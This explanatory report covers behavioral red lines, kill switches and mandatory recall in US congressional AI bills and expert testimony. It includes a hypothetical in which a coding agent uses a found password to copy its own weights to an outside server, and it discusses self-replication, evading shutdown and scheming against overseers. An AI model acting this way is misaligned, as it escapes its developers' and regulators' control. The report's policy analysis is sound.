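# Behavioral red lines and mandatory recall in congressional AI bills

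## What are a behavioral red line and a mandatory recall?

A behavioral red line is a rule triggered by something an AI system does, such as copying itself to other computers without authorization. It applies regardless of who built the system or how large it is. A mandatory recall is a legal duty to withdraw a product already on the market because it breaks a rule or is dangerous. Recalls are familiar for cars and toys but new to AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the US Senate for versions of both measures in July 2023.

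Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one is very expensive and produces a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download it, and the developer can never get every copy back. Besides writing text, many models now work as agents, which run code and operate other software for customers.

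Russell argues for rules about conduct because safety is hard to define. A general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways, he told reporters in Hong Kong, that "you can't easily write down what it means to be safe", as China Daily (2025) reported. It is much easier to write down a few things that nobody wants a system to do. He and eight other members of an expert council developed the idea in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which separates unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behavior by AI systems. Unacceptable behavior by a system is forbidden even when a human asks for it. In their example, an agent must not spy through webcams even if the spying would help with a legitimate request.

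Their candidates include self-replication, breaking into computer systems, defamation and discrimination, though they admitted that not every item meets their standards. They think a good red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid something obviously unacceptable, and hold across contexts, countries and times. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. They did not raise this doubt about self-replication or break-ins.

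### One copied file under four kinds of rule

Suppose a company rents out a frontier model as a coding agent, and a customer asks the agent to repair a billing program. Partway through the job, the agent finds a password to the company's storage and, without being asked, copies its own weights to a server that a stranger controls. An engineer at the company notices four days later. Has anyone broken the law?

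If a behavioral red line prohibits copying, the copying itself is the violation, even if the customer's request was innocent and regardless of the model's size. A court cannot fine an AI model, so the statute has to name a person or company that is responsible for the system's conduct, and the developer is the natural choice. The statute also has to settle whether a developer that took every reasonable precaution is still liable.

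It is less obvious when the breach happens. Self-replication usually means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other machines without authorization. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts only a separate, running copy that has the same functionality and that the system made without human help. By that definition the agent has not yet replicated, since weights on a disk do nothing until someone or something loads them. The developer would violate a rule against unauthorized copying of weights on the first night, but would violate a rule against self-replication in the paper's sense only when the copy starts up, perhaps on a machine that the company cannot see. Either moment matters because a system that can put itself on other machines can escape termination, a concern the paper takes from Russell.

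The statute must also set out what happens after a breach. The World Economic Forum group mentions fines, liability and other penalties, but it hopes much of the effect will come before any breach. It wants developers to be required to give high-confidence guarantees that a system will not cross the line, and it wants lines that a simple filter on the model's outputs could not satisfy.

A capability threshold is a rule triggered by what a system is able to do, whether or not it has done it. Drafters can easily write one when they mean to write a behavioral red line. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* (the Global Call for AI Red Lines), an international campaign that began in September 2025. Its examples of red lines on AI behaviors include a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly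 improving themselves" without explicit human authorization, although that ban is triggered by what a system can do.

Under such a rule, the coding agent's developer broke the law months earlier, when it built or released a model that could copy itself. The events of that night only prove that the model had the ability. If the company's tests had missed it, the outcome would depend on whether the statute goes by what the model can actually do or by what the tests found. Crossing the threshold usually leads to a halt or a demand for stronger safeguards. The campaign's organizers quote a voluntary version from OpenAI, which committed to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyber-offense capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A threshold can work before any harm occurs, but it also stops models that would never have misbehaved, and it relies heavily on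 tests.

A use ban forbids people to use AI for a named purpose. *Appel mondial* gives the example of handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and the World Economic Forum group points to the limits that the European Union's AI Act places on AI-based video surveillance. Under a use ban, the coding agent breaks no law by copying itself. The customer wanted a billing program repaired, the company wanted to sell a coding service, and neither purpose is banned. A use ban would apply only if a person had told the agent to copy itself and the statute named that purpose. That person would commit the offense by giving the instruction and would face a penalty afterwards, as with most laws about human conduct.

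The last kind of rule, a process duty, requires someone to test, document, report or submit to audit, but forbids no outcome. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) contains a clear example. The bill comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and is listed in the House's citation record as introduced on July 23, 2026. Lieu's July 13 draft would make the Department of Homeland Security require certain large developers to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

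One kind of covered incident is a "loss-of-control scenario". Loss of control ordinarily means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Lieu's wider definition covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing. He gives a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as an example, so the coding agent's conduct very likely qualifies.

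A bill can list the behaviors that a red line would forbid without forbidding any of them. In this example, the company breaks the law only if it fails to report the copying within 15 days of the engineer's discovery. The penalty can then reach $2 million a day, although the draft excuses a trivial lapse that the company corrects within 30 days. The duty to report covers only systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices, and companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology, so a startup would not have to report the same behavior in a small model.

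### Refusing a license, ordering a shutdown, recalling the product

Each of those rules determines who is at fault, but removing the model from circulation requires a separate power. Legislators have several to choose from.

The earliest option is to refuse a license before release. The developer must first persuade a regulator, perhaps with a safety case. The World Economic Forum group uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. If the regulator refuses, the company may not sell the coding agent, and it breaks the law on the day of release if it does. If the regulator approves, the company has complied with the law, even if the agent copies itself months later, unless the company misled the regulator. To act at that point, the regulator needs a separate power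 to revoke the license, which is effectively a recall. A release license also does little about a model that copies itself during the company's internal work, before the company has applied for a license. However, the group argues that penalties after the fact may not be enough when the stakes are high, and a license is one of the few tools that operate beforehand.

A shutdown order is a government order to stop or limit a running AI system, usually in an emergency. Under Lieu's bill, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security first consults the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence. If the Secretary then finds that there has been a covered incident, he or she may order the company to act in proportion to it. The action could range from cutting off a single account to shutting the model down for everyone. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains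 that the company, not the government, carries out the order on its own machines, and officials check afterwards.

The company can receive such an order without having done anything wrong. It breaks the law only if it disobeys, and the penalty is then up to $20 million a day. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. It can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The company can stop the model on its own servers, but it probably can't stop the second copy on the stranger's server.

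A mandatory recall requires a developer to withdraw a model from every customer, including the thousands whose agents only repaired billing programs, once the model has broken a rule or turned out to be dangerous. Depending on the statute, the duty arises automatically or after an agency's finding, and the developer commits an offense by failing to withdraw the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary "may" act and may choose a milder measure. Withdrawal is technically simple when a model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can stop serving it, but it is close to impossible for an open-weight model. The stray copy of the coding agent poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

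A recall for breaking a rule requires a rule that the product itself can break. If the law imposes only a duty to report, a company that reports on time has a legally compliant product, even if the product has copied itself and the copies are outside the company's control. A recall would then require a finding that the product is dangerous. If a behavioral red line prohibited self-copying, the copying alone would be grounds for a recall.

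### How a proposal moves through Congress

Behavioral red lines and mandatory recalls remain hypothetical until Congress passes a statute. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which receives a number (H.R. in the House, S. in the Senate) and normally goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee's chair decides whether it goes any further. The committee may hold a hearing with witnesses, but the key step is the markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). The bill then needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders largely control in the House. In the Senate, a determined minority can hold off a final vote unless, usually, 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Both chambers must pass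 identical text before the president can sign or veto it. A sponsor can also try to attach a bill's language to a larger one that Congress is almost sure to pass, above all the annual defense authorization act. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) found that, among Senate bills that got beyond the committee stage, 36 became law inside larger packages in the Congress of 2017 to 2019, compared with 102 in the Congress of 2021 to 2023.

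Most bills die in committees, which receive far more of them than they can pursue. In the Congress of 2023 to 2025, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, while the House produced less than one law for every two members, according to Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. That is a success rate of about 2 percent at best, but it understates how much text becomes law, because parts of a failed bill can be included in other laws. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska introduced 59 bills in those two years, and none became law on its own, but substantial parts of 11 ended up in other people's laws. The current Congress has been even less productive. It enacted 79 laws in its first fourteen and a half months and was on pace for about 130 out of more than 23,000 proposals, according to TribLive's analysis of GovTrack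 data, which cautioned that Congress tends to enact more late in its term.

A bill expires if it has not become law when a Congress ends, as the Library of Congress' *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020) explains. A sponsor has to reintroduce it for the next Congress to consider it. The 118th Congress ran from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *118th Congress*), and the 119th ends on January 3, 2027 (Ballotpedia, *119th United States Congress*). Russell testified in the first summer of the 118th Congress, and the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced with less than six months left in the 119th.

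A low success rate is weak evidence about any one bill, and a bill that fails still records what its sponsors wanted the law to forbid, require or withdraw. Members of Congress who worried about AI systems escaping control could have proposed a red line, a threshold, a use ban or a process duty, and backed it with a license, a shutdown order or a recall. Which did they choose, and why?

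## What did academic witnesses ask Congress to forbid and withdraw?

Senators heard the case for both measures on July 25, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Two of the three witnesses were academics, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. The third witness, Dario Amodei, runs the AI company Anthropic. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, called those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the committee's official record, *Oversight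 of A.I.* (2024).

Blumenthal opened by proposing licenses for companies doing high-risk AI work, outside testing and audits, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency about AI models. He mentioned the public's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", but none of his proposed rules applied to what a system does on its own.

### Russell's ban, kill switch and recall

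Russell endorsed licensing, outside testing and a national agency, then made four requests of his own. He said people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine. He said no algorithm, especially one connected to nuclear weapons, should be able to decide to kill a human being. He wanted a kill switch that developers would have to use when a system copies itself or breaks into other computers. He also said that "systems that break the rules must be recalled from the market", whether they defame a real person or help terrorists build a biological weapon.

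Only the request about killing is a ban in the ordinary sense, because it forbids people to build or field a certain kind of product, and someone could violate it before the product had hurt anyone. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* suggests that the simplest version would keep computers from controlling any physical device designed to injure, including a door camera with a weapon attached. Russell thought a general ban on lethal autonomous weapons would be politically difficult. He saw a better chance of keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because the United States and China had both said it should have no part in them.

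The kill switch is a shutdown that the provider must carry out without waiting for a government order. In his written testimony, Russell calls it a "termination obligation" and takes it from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group. The provider would have to build in a mechanism that demonstrably works and that also stops any copies or other active programs the system has made. It would then have to use the mechanism when it detects certain conditions, and the one example Russell gives is self-replication.

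A recall takes the product off the market, and the spoken and written versions of the testimony differ on when it applies. The spoken version implied that a developer must switch off a model that copies itself but recall one that defames someone. The written version lists self-replication and breaking into other computers first among the behaviors for which a system "should be withdrawn from the market immediately", possibly with a fine for the provider. Its summary also refers to "basic safety requirements whose violation should result in removal from the market". Under the spoken version, a developer that had stopped one runaway copy could go on selling the same model to everyone else.

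Russell calls self-replication unacceptable and proposes shutdown and withdrawal as consequences. He does not use the word "ban" for it in either version, but it is still a behavioral red line because the system's conduct triggers the consequences.

Russell tightened his proposal on December 6, 2023, in a statement for a Senate forum on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) now calls the unacceptable behaviors "red lines" and wants any system that crosses one terminated as well as removed from the market. He also extends the rule to open-source systems. To ensure that all copies could be removed, each would have to register itself and contain code that a regulator could trigger to shut it down. Under his July proposal, the provider controlled the shutdown switch.

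| What the system does | Spoken, July 2023 | Written, July 2023 | Written, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can decide to kill a person | Ban | Ban | Not listed |
| Copies itself | Kill switch | Termination and withdrawal | Termination and removal |
| Breaks into other computers | Kill switch | Withdrawal | Termination and removal |
| Defames a real person | Recall | Withdrawal | Termination and removal |
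| Helps build biological weapons | Recall | Withdrawal | Not listed |
| Leaks secrets | Not listed | Withdrawal, as a possible rule | Termination and removal, for classified information |

The gaps in the last column probably mean little, because Russell offered the December list only as examples and referred senators to his July testimony for his other proposals.

The plan for open-source copies looks weak because the December statement itself describes removing the safety "guardrails" from an open-source model as trivially easy, and someone who can do that can probably remove termination code too. In July, Russell had proposed a more radical approach, in which computer hardware would run only programs that came with a proof of their own safety or, at first, a signature from an authorized producer. He thought this might be feasible because very few companies can make advanced chips, though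 he admitted that the switch would require a great deal from governments, industry and users.

### Why start from unacceptable behavior?

In his written testimony, Russell explains that he does not propose forbidding dangerous AI systems directly because nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that would lead to them. Regulators also cannot require a safe design, as they do with standard nuclear reactors, because no accepted safe design exists for a general-purpose AI system.

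Both problems come from how developers train these systems. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, but nobody understands how the result works. Good performance in testing is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Russell's group found that an average player could use an unusual but legal style of play to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player.

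A list of unacceptable behaviors doesn't require a general definition of danger or a safe design. Russell calls such rules necessary conditions for safety, but says that a system could satisfy all of them and still cause harm.

He would put the burden of proof on providers, as in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, where they have to show that a product meets the safety criteria before selling it. He also cites sandwiches, which food safety experts told him face far more regulations than AI does. If an AI provider cannot show that its system complies, "so be it". At the hearing he anticipated the objection that preventing bad behavior is too hard because language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help. "This is no excuse," he said. Accepting that excuse in a safety law seems hard to justify, since it would give the lightest obligations to the companies that understood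 their products least.

The July testimony is unclear about timing. It states the principle that proof comes before sale, but the remedy it describes is withdrawal after a system has misbehaved. In December, Russell wrote that regulators could at least demand proof, before a system's release, that it would not cross the listed red lines. That proposal combines a behavioral red line with something close to a license.

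Russell's standard was extremely demanding for 2023. He reported in his testimony that ChatGPT had falsely described a law professor as guilty of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor as a convicted briber. Further training with human feedback had made several kinds of bad answer rarer but had not eliminated them. If one defamatory sentence is enough for a recall, the rule might well have removed every chatbot from the market. Russell does not say how many violations he would tolerate. He told the senators that a recall should last until the company can show that its system "will never do that again". But the nuclear standard he praised at the same hearing allows a small risk. He said regulators had once accepted designs that might have a major core accident every 10,000 years, and now required 10 million years between accidents. For defamation, companies could meet a similar limit more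 easily than they could guarantee that a violation would never recur. Such a limit would make less sense for self-replication if a single escape could be irreversible.

Russell's most distinctive argument for recall is that the threat of being put out of business would push a company to spend its own money on understanding its systems, or on redesigning them until it could. He estimated that $10 billion a month was going into startups trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the board. This was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no government agency could match it. His argument seems right if companies believe that a government would really keep a popular product off the market, but the threat also gives them a reason to hide violations. Russell partly addressed that problem later in the hearing, when he said that mandatory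 incident reporting would have to come before an involuntary recall.

### Bengio's thresholds and licenses

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, feared some of the same behavior. He imagined an AI system with superhuman programming skills, internet access and a bank account, and asked whether anyone could rule out its breaking into other computers and copying itself to avoid a shutdown. But he wanted governments to act before a system could do these things, and did not propose a rule that such conduct would trigger.

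In his written testimony, he calls for banning powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe" and for setting a capability threshold, using criminal law to restrict or prohibit developing and deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. He also proposes licenses for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and independent audits. Some methods would face strict requirements or a ban until there was clear evidence that they were safe, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and may lead it to develop goals nobody chose. He told the senators that governments should also stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models for anyone to download.

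The two professors agreed on most things, and when Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked for final recommendations, Bengio presented his as an addition to Russell's. Their proposals have different weaknesses and work better together. Bengio warned in his testimony that people tend to fix loopholes only after someone or something has exploited them, and that with superhuman AI there may be few chances to get it right. A recall that begins after a model has copied itself is reactive in this way. Capability thresholds are meant to act earlier, but they depend on tests that can miss things, and Amodei told the same hearing that the science of testing AI systems was "in its infancy". A developer could pass every test in good faith and then learn from the model's behavior that the tests were wrong, and a law with only a threshold might not cover that case.

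By December the professors' positions had moved closer together. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for the same Senate forum as Russell's, Bengio (2023) proposed treating a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proves otherwise, as with a new drug. He wanted this proof before full training as well as before deployment. That is earlier than Russell's deadline, which would matter if a model could escape during development. Bengio also asked for controls to detect and prevent self-replication, and for a one-way off-switch that a regulator could trigger. He doubted that developers would always use their own switch, since a dangerous system might be too profitable to turn off and an unscrupulous developer might want it to do harm.

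Bengio still wanted to use computing power as a rough guide to which systems need close control, because regulators often cannot know a system's properties before someone builds it. Russell's red lines would also apply to small models.

### How the senators responded

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether legislation should require a kill switch. He said that Russell had recommended "an obligation to be able to terminate an AI system" and compared this to what Microsoft called "safety brakes". His paraphrase omitted Russell's requirement that providers also use the switch under specified conditions. Russell's proposal would require a company to shut down a self-copying model, while Blumenthal's version would require only that the company be able to do so.

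Amodei, the head of an AI company, answered in July 2023 that the requirement made a lot of sense, and he also endorsed some form of recall. He said tests should ideally catch dangers before release but would probably fail at least once, so "we also need a mechanism for recalling things", or for modifying them. He did not commit to Russell's automatic version, and a power to modify a model is much milder than a duty to withdraw it.

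Blumenthal liked the concept of recall but doubted how well recalls work. He and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and he remembered consumers who did nothing after a recall notice. He said a recall needed "teeth" and "a cop on the AI beat". Consumers' failure to act is less of a problem for a model on the developer's own servers, because customers do not have to return anything. Enforcement against the developer is a fair concern whether or not the developer hosts the model.

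The other senators who spoke had different priorities. Hawley asked mostly about corporate control of AI, supply chains and the treatment of workers, and stressed individuals' right to sue. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was worried about election deepfakes and phone scams, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Nobody objected to Russell's red lines or asked him how a statute should define them, though much of the legal difficulty is in those definitions.

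Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell chose a regulatory agency and the removal of systems from the market if they "violate a certain set of unacceptable behaviors". He left out the kill switch. Hawley then turned to whether AI companies should pay people for their data, and Blumenthal closed by returning to the need for a new agency.

### From Senate testimony to international red lines

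Russell and Bengio also promoted red lines abroad. With the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, they started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists that held its fifth session in London in 2026 (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*). The second meeting, held in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, produced a statement with 24 signatories and five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assistance with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception (AI Safety in China newsletter). Russell and Bengio were among the signatories (Silicon UK, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*).

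IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* contains both capability thresholds and rules about behavior. The replication rule is that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The words "be able to" make this a capability threshold. It covers creating a new AI of similar or greater ability as well as making an exact copy. The power rule restricts behavior, forbidding any system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The cyberattack rule covers autonomous attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", as Silicon UK quotes it. A break-in that caused no harm would cross Russell's 2023 line but perhaps not this one.

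The deception line is new and unusually narrow. It covers a system that misleads its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines. Such a system could undermine the proof that Russell wanted developers to provide, because regulators would be relying on misleading test results.

A second IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice later in 2024, would again put the burden of proof on frontier developers, requiring them to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like those from Beijing. It also suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. This incentive is similar to the one behind Russell's recall, but it works between countries rather than on a single product.

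Russell went further than the Beijing wording in a 2024 text for UNESCO, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes. He would forbid attempts at self-replication, "successful or otherwise, because these indicate unacceptable intent". The coding agent that copied its weights to a stranger's server would very likely have broken that rule on the first night, before anyone ran the copy. Covering attempts would also make the rule easier to enforce, since a developer can see an attempt on its own machines more easily than a running copy on someone else's. The word "intent" is less helpful, because a court would have to decide what it means for software.

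The most prominent statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, appeared on September 22, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. In its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. Its website now lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

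The campaign reached a wider group than computer scientists, and its examples are broader too. Besides nuclear command, they include lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring, cyberattacks and the impersonation of people, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Most of these are things that people do with AI, so the rules against them would be use bans. Russell had already raised concerns about two of them, autonomous killing and impersonation, in his first two requests to the Senate.

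Self-replication and cyberattacks are the most consistently listed red lines. Both appear in Russell's testimony, his December statement, the Beijing list and the World Economic Forum's 2025 examples, and the Global Call suggests a line on each. Help with weapons of mass destruction appears nearly as often, while power seeking and deception are mainly concerns of the Beijing group. Russell's lists include defamation but the Beijing list does not, perhaps because defamation is a familiar harm with little bearing on whether humans keep control.

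The idea of recall spread less widely than the red lines did. The Venice statement's market-access proposal comes closest to recall. The Global Call's published examples cover what to prohibit, but not withdrawing a product that has already crossed a line.

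## What did the AI safety bills of 2023 to 2025 require instead?

Six weeks after the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for AI legislation. It included the regulatory agency Russell had asked them for, but not his proposal to remove misbehaving systems from the market. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* dates the announcement to September 8, 2023, and quotes Blumenthal calling the plan "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections".

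Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's plan was a framework rather than a bill. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with the oversight body and seek a license (Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*). They would also have to test models for potential harm before deployment and disclose failures after launch (WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023)). The oversight body would enforce the rules, and private citizens could sue (Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh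 Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023)).

All of these conditions concern what the company does. If a licensed company's coding agent copied itself to a stranger's server, the company would have to disclose the failure, but none of the reported conditions prohibits the copying.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. The frontier AI bill he and Hawley introduced two years later had no licensing system.

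### Regulating AI by its use

Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, took a milder approach in S. 3312, which he introduced on November 15, 2023. Its seven cosponsors came from both parties and included Klobuchar, who had taken part in the July hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee later replaced the entire text. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) contains both versions, and this section describes the replacement.

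S. 3312 regulates AI by its use. Its strictest rules apply to "critical-impact" systems, which make or substantially shape decisions about criminal justice, the operation of critical infrastructure such as power grids, or the collection of people's biometric data without their consent. The use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. Lighter rules cover "high-impact" systems, which decide who gets housing, jobs, credit, health care and similar goods. The computing power used in training doesn't affect the classification, so a small model that helps run a water plant could be a critical-impact system even though a frontier model that repairs billing programs would not be.

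Most duties fall on the company that deploys a system, which may not be the one that built it. The company must assess a critical-impact system's risks at least 30 days before deploying it, update the assessment at least every two years, and send the Commerce Department a report on each assessment. The department would also write testing standards, and the company would certify that its own system meets them, much as carmakers do with their cars. The 2023 version called this "self-certification", and the committee dropped "self" from the heading but kept the arrangement.

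Under S. 3312, the commerce secretary may not block a system's release on the basis of the risk report. The committee kept this restriction from the original bill. If a deployed system violates a standard, the secretary must order "remedial action", and the company must report what it has done. The bill doesn't define remedial action. This is the closest the bill comes to a recall, because withdrawal might be the only adequate remedy for some faults, but a company could argue that a software update was enough.

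The fine for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the deployed product, whichever is greater. The secretary may ban a company from deploying covered systems only if the company breaks the law intentionally, but the Justice Department could ask a court to stop violations of the certification rules.

Two provisions resemble Russell's requests. Online platforms would have to tell users that they use generative AI, which partly meets his demand that people know when they are dealing with a machine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on ways to detect and mitigate "anomalous behavior" in AI systems. Self-copying might well count as anomalous, but the bill calls only for research and best practices on such behavior.

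The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. It didn't report the bill to the full Senate until December 18, when the bill went on the calendar, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. That Congress ended 16 days later without a Senate vote on the bill.

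### A government veto over release

The day after S. 3312 reached the calendar, Mitt Romney of Utah and four other senators introduced a bill specifically about frontier models. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S. 5616, covers models that were trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, are available to users in the United States, and are either broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

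A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Before release, the developer would run the evaluation and send in the results. The head of the office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not sufficiently reduced one of the five risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years, and other violations would bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

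This is a capability threshold with a veto, close to what Bengio had requested. The evaluation would measure how much a model's outputs increase risk above a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of these threats without the model. It is designed to detect models that help people do harm, not models that act against their operators' wishes.

The bill says that the office "may not require" developers to use the evaluation to test for any risk outside the five. MacKenzie described the bill more broadly in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a press release from an advocacy group that supported it, writing that it would guard against both the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A test in the cyber category might detect whether a model has the hacking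 skills it would need to escape, but the office could not require a test of whether the model tends to escape. The bill, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), also calls for a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years. That study could cover misalignment, but it leads only to a report to Congress.

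Once a model has passed review, the bill also provides no way to reopen the decision because of something the model has done since. The office can open a review only after a developer gives notice that it wants to deploy a model, or when a developer whose model was prohibited asks for another review. The attorney general can go to court to enforce the bill's requirements, but a developer that evaluated its model honestly and followed the required standards would not have broken any of them.

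AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction. The bill expired 15 days later, as its sponsors almost certainly expected so late in the Congress. It probably served mostly as a draft for others to use.

### Loss of control as something to measure

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own frontier AI bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), on September 29, 2025. It comes much closer to Russell's concerns than the other bills do. It defines "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" and mentions self-replication, but it does not prohibit any of them.

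The bill covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Romney's bill. The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That requirement could become a problem if developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power. The bill directs the secretary to plan for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

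The Energy Department would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The program would run standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Expert teams would attack the systems using methods at least as strong as those real attackers would probably use. Outside assessors would run their own tests where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the program had identified.

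Hawley's bill requires every covered developer to take part in the program. On request, a developer must hand over whatever the program needs, which may include the system's code, training data and model weights. These duties apply to anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run, so they can begin before the model exists. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum daily penalty in Romney's bill.

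The bar on deployment depends on the developer's cooperation, not on test results, although it resembles a licensing requirement. Suppose the coding agent's developer joins the program and supplies everything the department requests, and the agent copies itself in every test. The department must describe the danger in its report, but the developer may then release the agent, because the bill gives nobody the power to block it over its test results.

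In practice the department might have more influence than that. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not say when a developer has participated enough, so officials could delay a release by asking for more information. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concludes that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight, but calls the combination of information demands and penalties a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is "certain to morph" into active regulation. The "de facto" description seems right, but "certain" is too strong, since the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and its recommendations would not be binding.

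The bill has no express recall power either, although its bar on deployment might sometimes work like one. "Deploy" includes providing access to a system, so a company that kept selling access after refusing to hand over its weights would arguably be deploying illegally every day until it cooperated or stopped. But the bar would work this way only against a company that refused to cooperate, and one that cooperated fully could keep selling a model that had escaped.

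#### A definition too broad to be a ban

An adverse AI incident can be a loss-of-control scenario, scheming, a threat to critical infrastructure, a risk that adversaries will use the system as a weapon, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. It can also be an attempt at any of these. Scheming means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding its capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism.

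The definition of a loss-of-control scenario has seven alternatives. A system meets it by:

- acting contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviating from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- changing its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operating beyond its intended scope;
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones;
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
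- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last alternative in the definition requires harm. A customer-service bot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French meets the definition, because it has acted contrary to its instructions. If the bill prohibited loss-of-control scenarios, it would probably make every existing chatbot illegal, so a drafter who wanted to turn the definition into a behavioral red line would have to cut most of it. The breadth is much less of a problem when the definition only guides testers, because they can concentrate on the serious cases.

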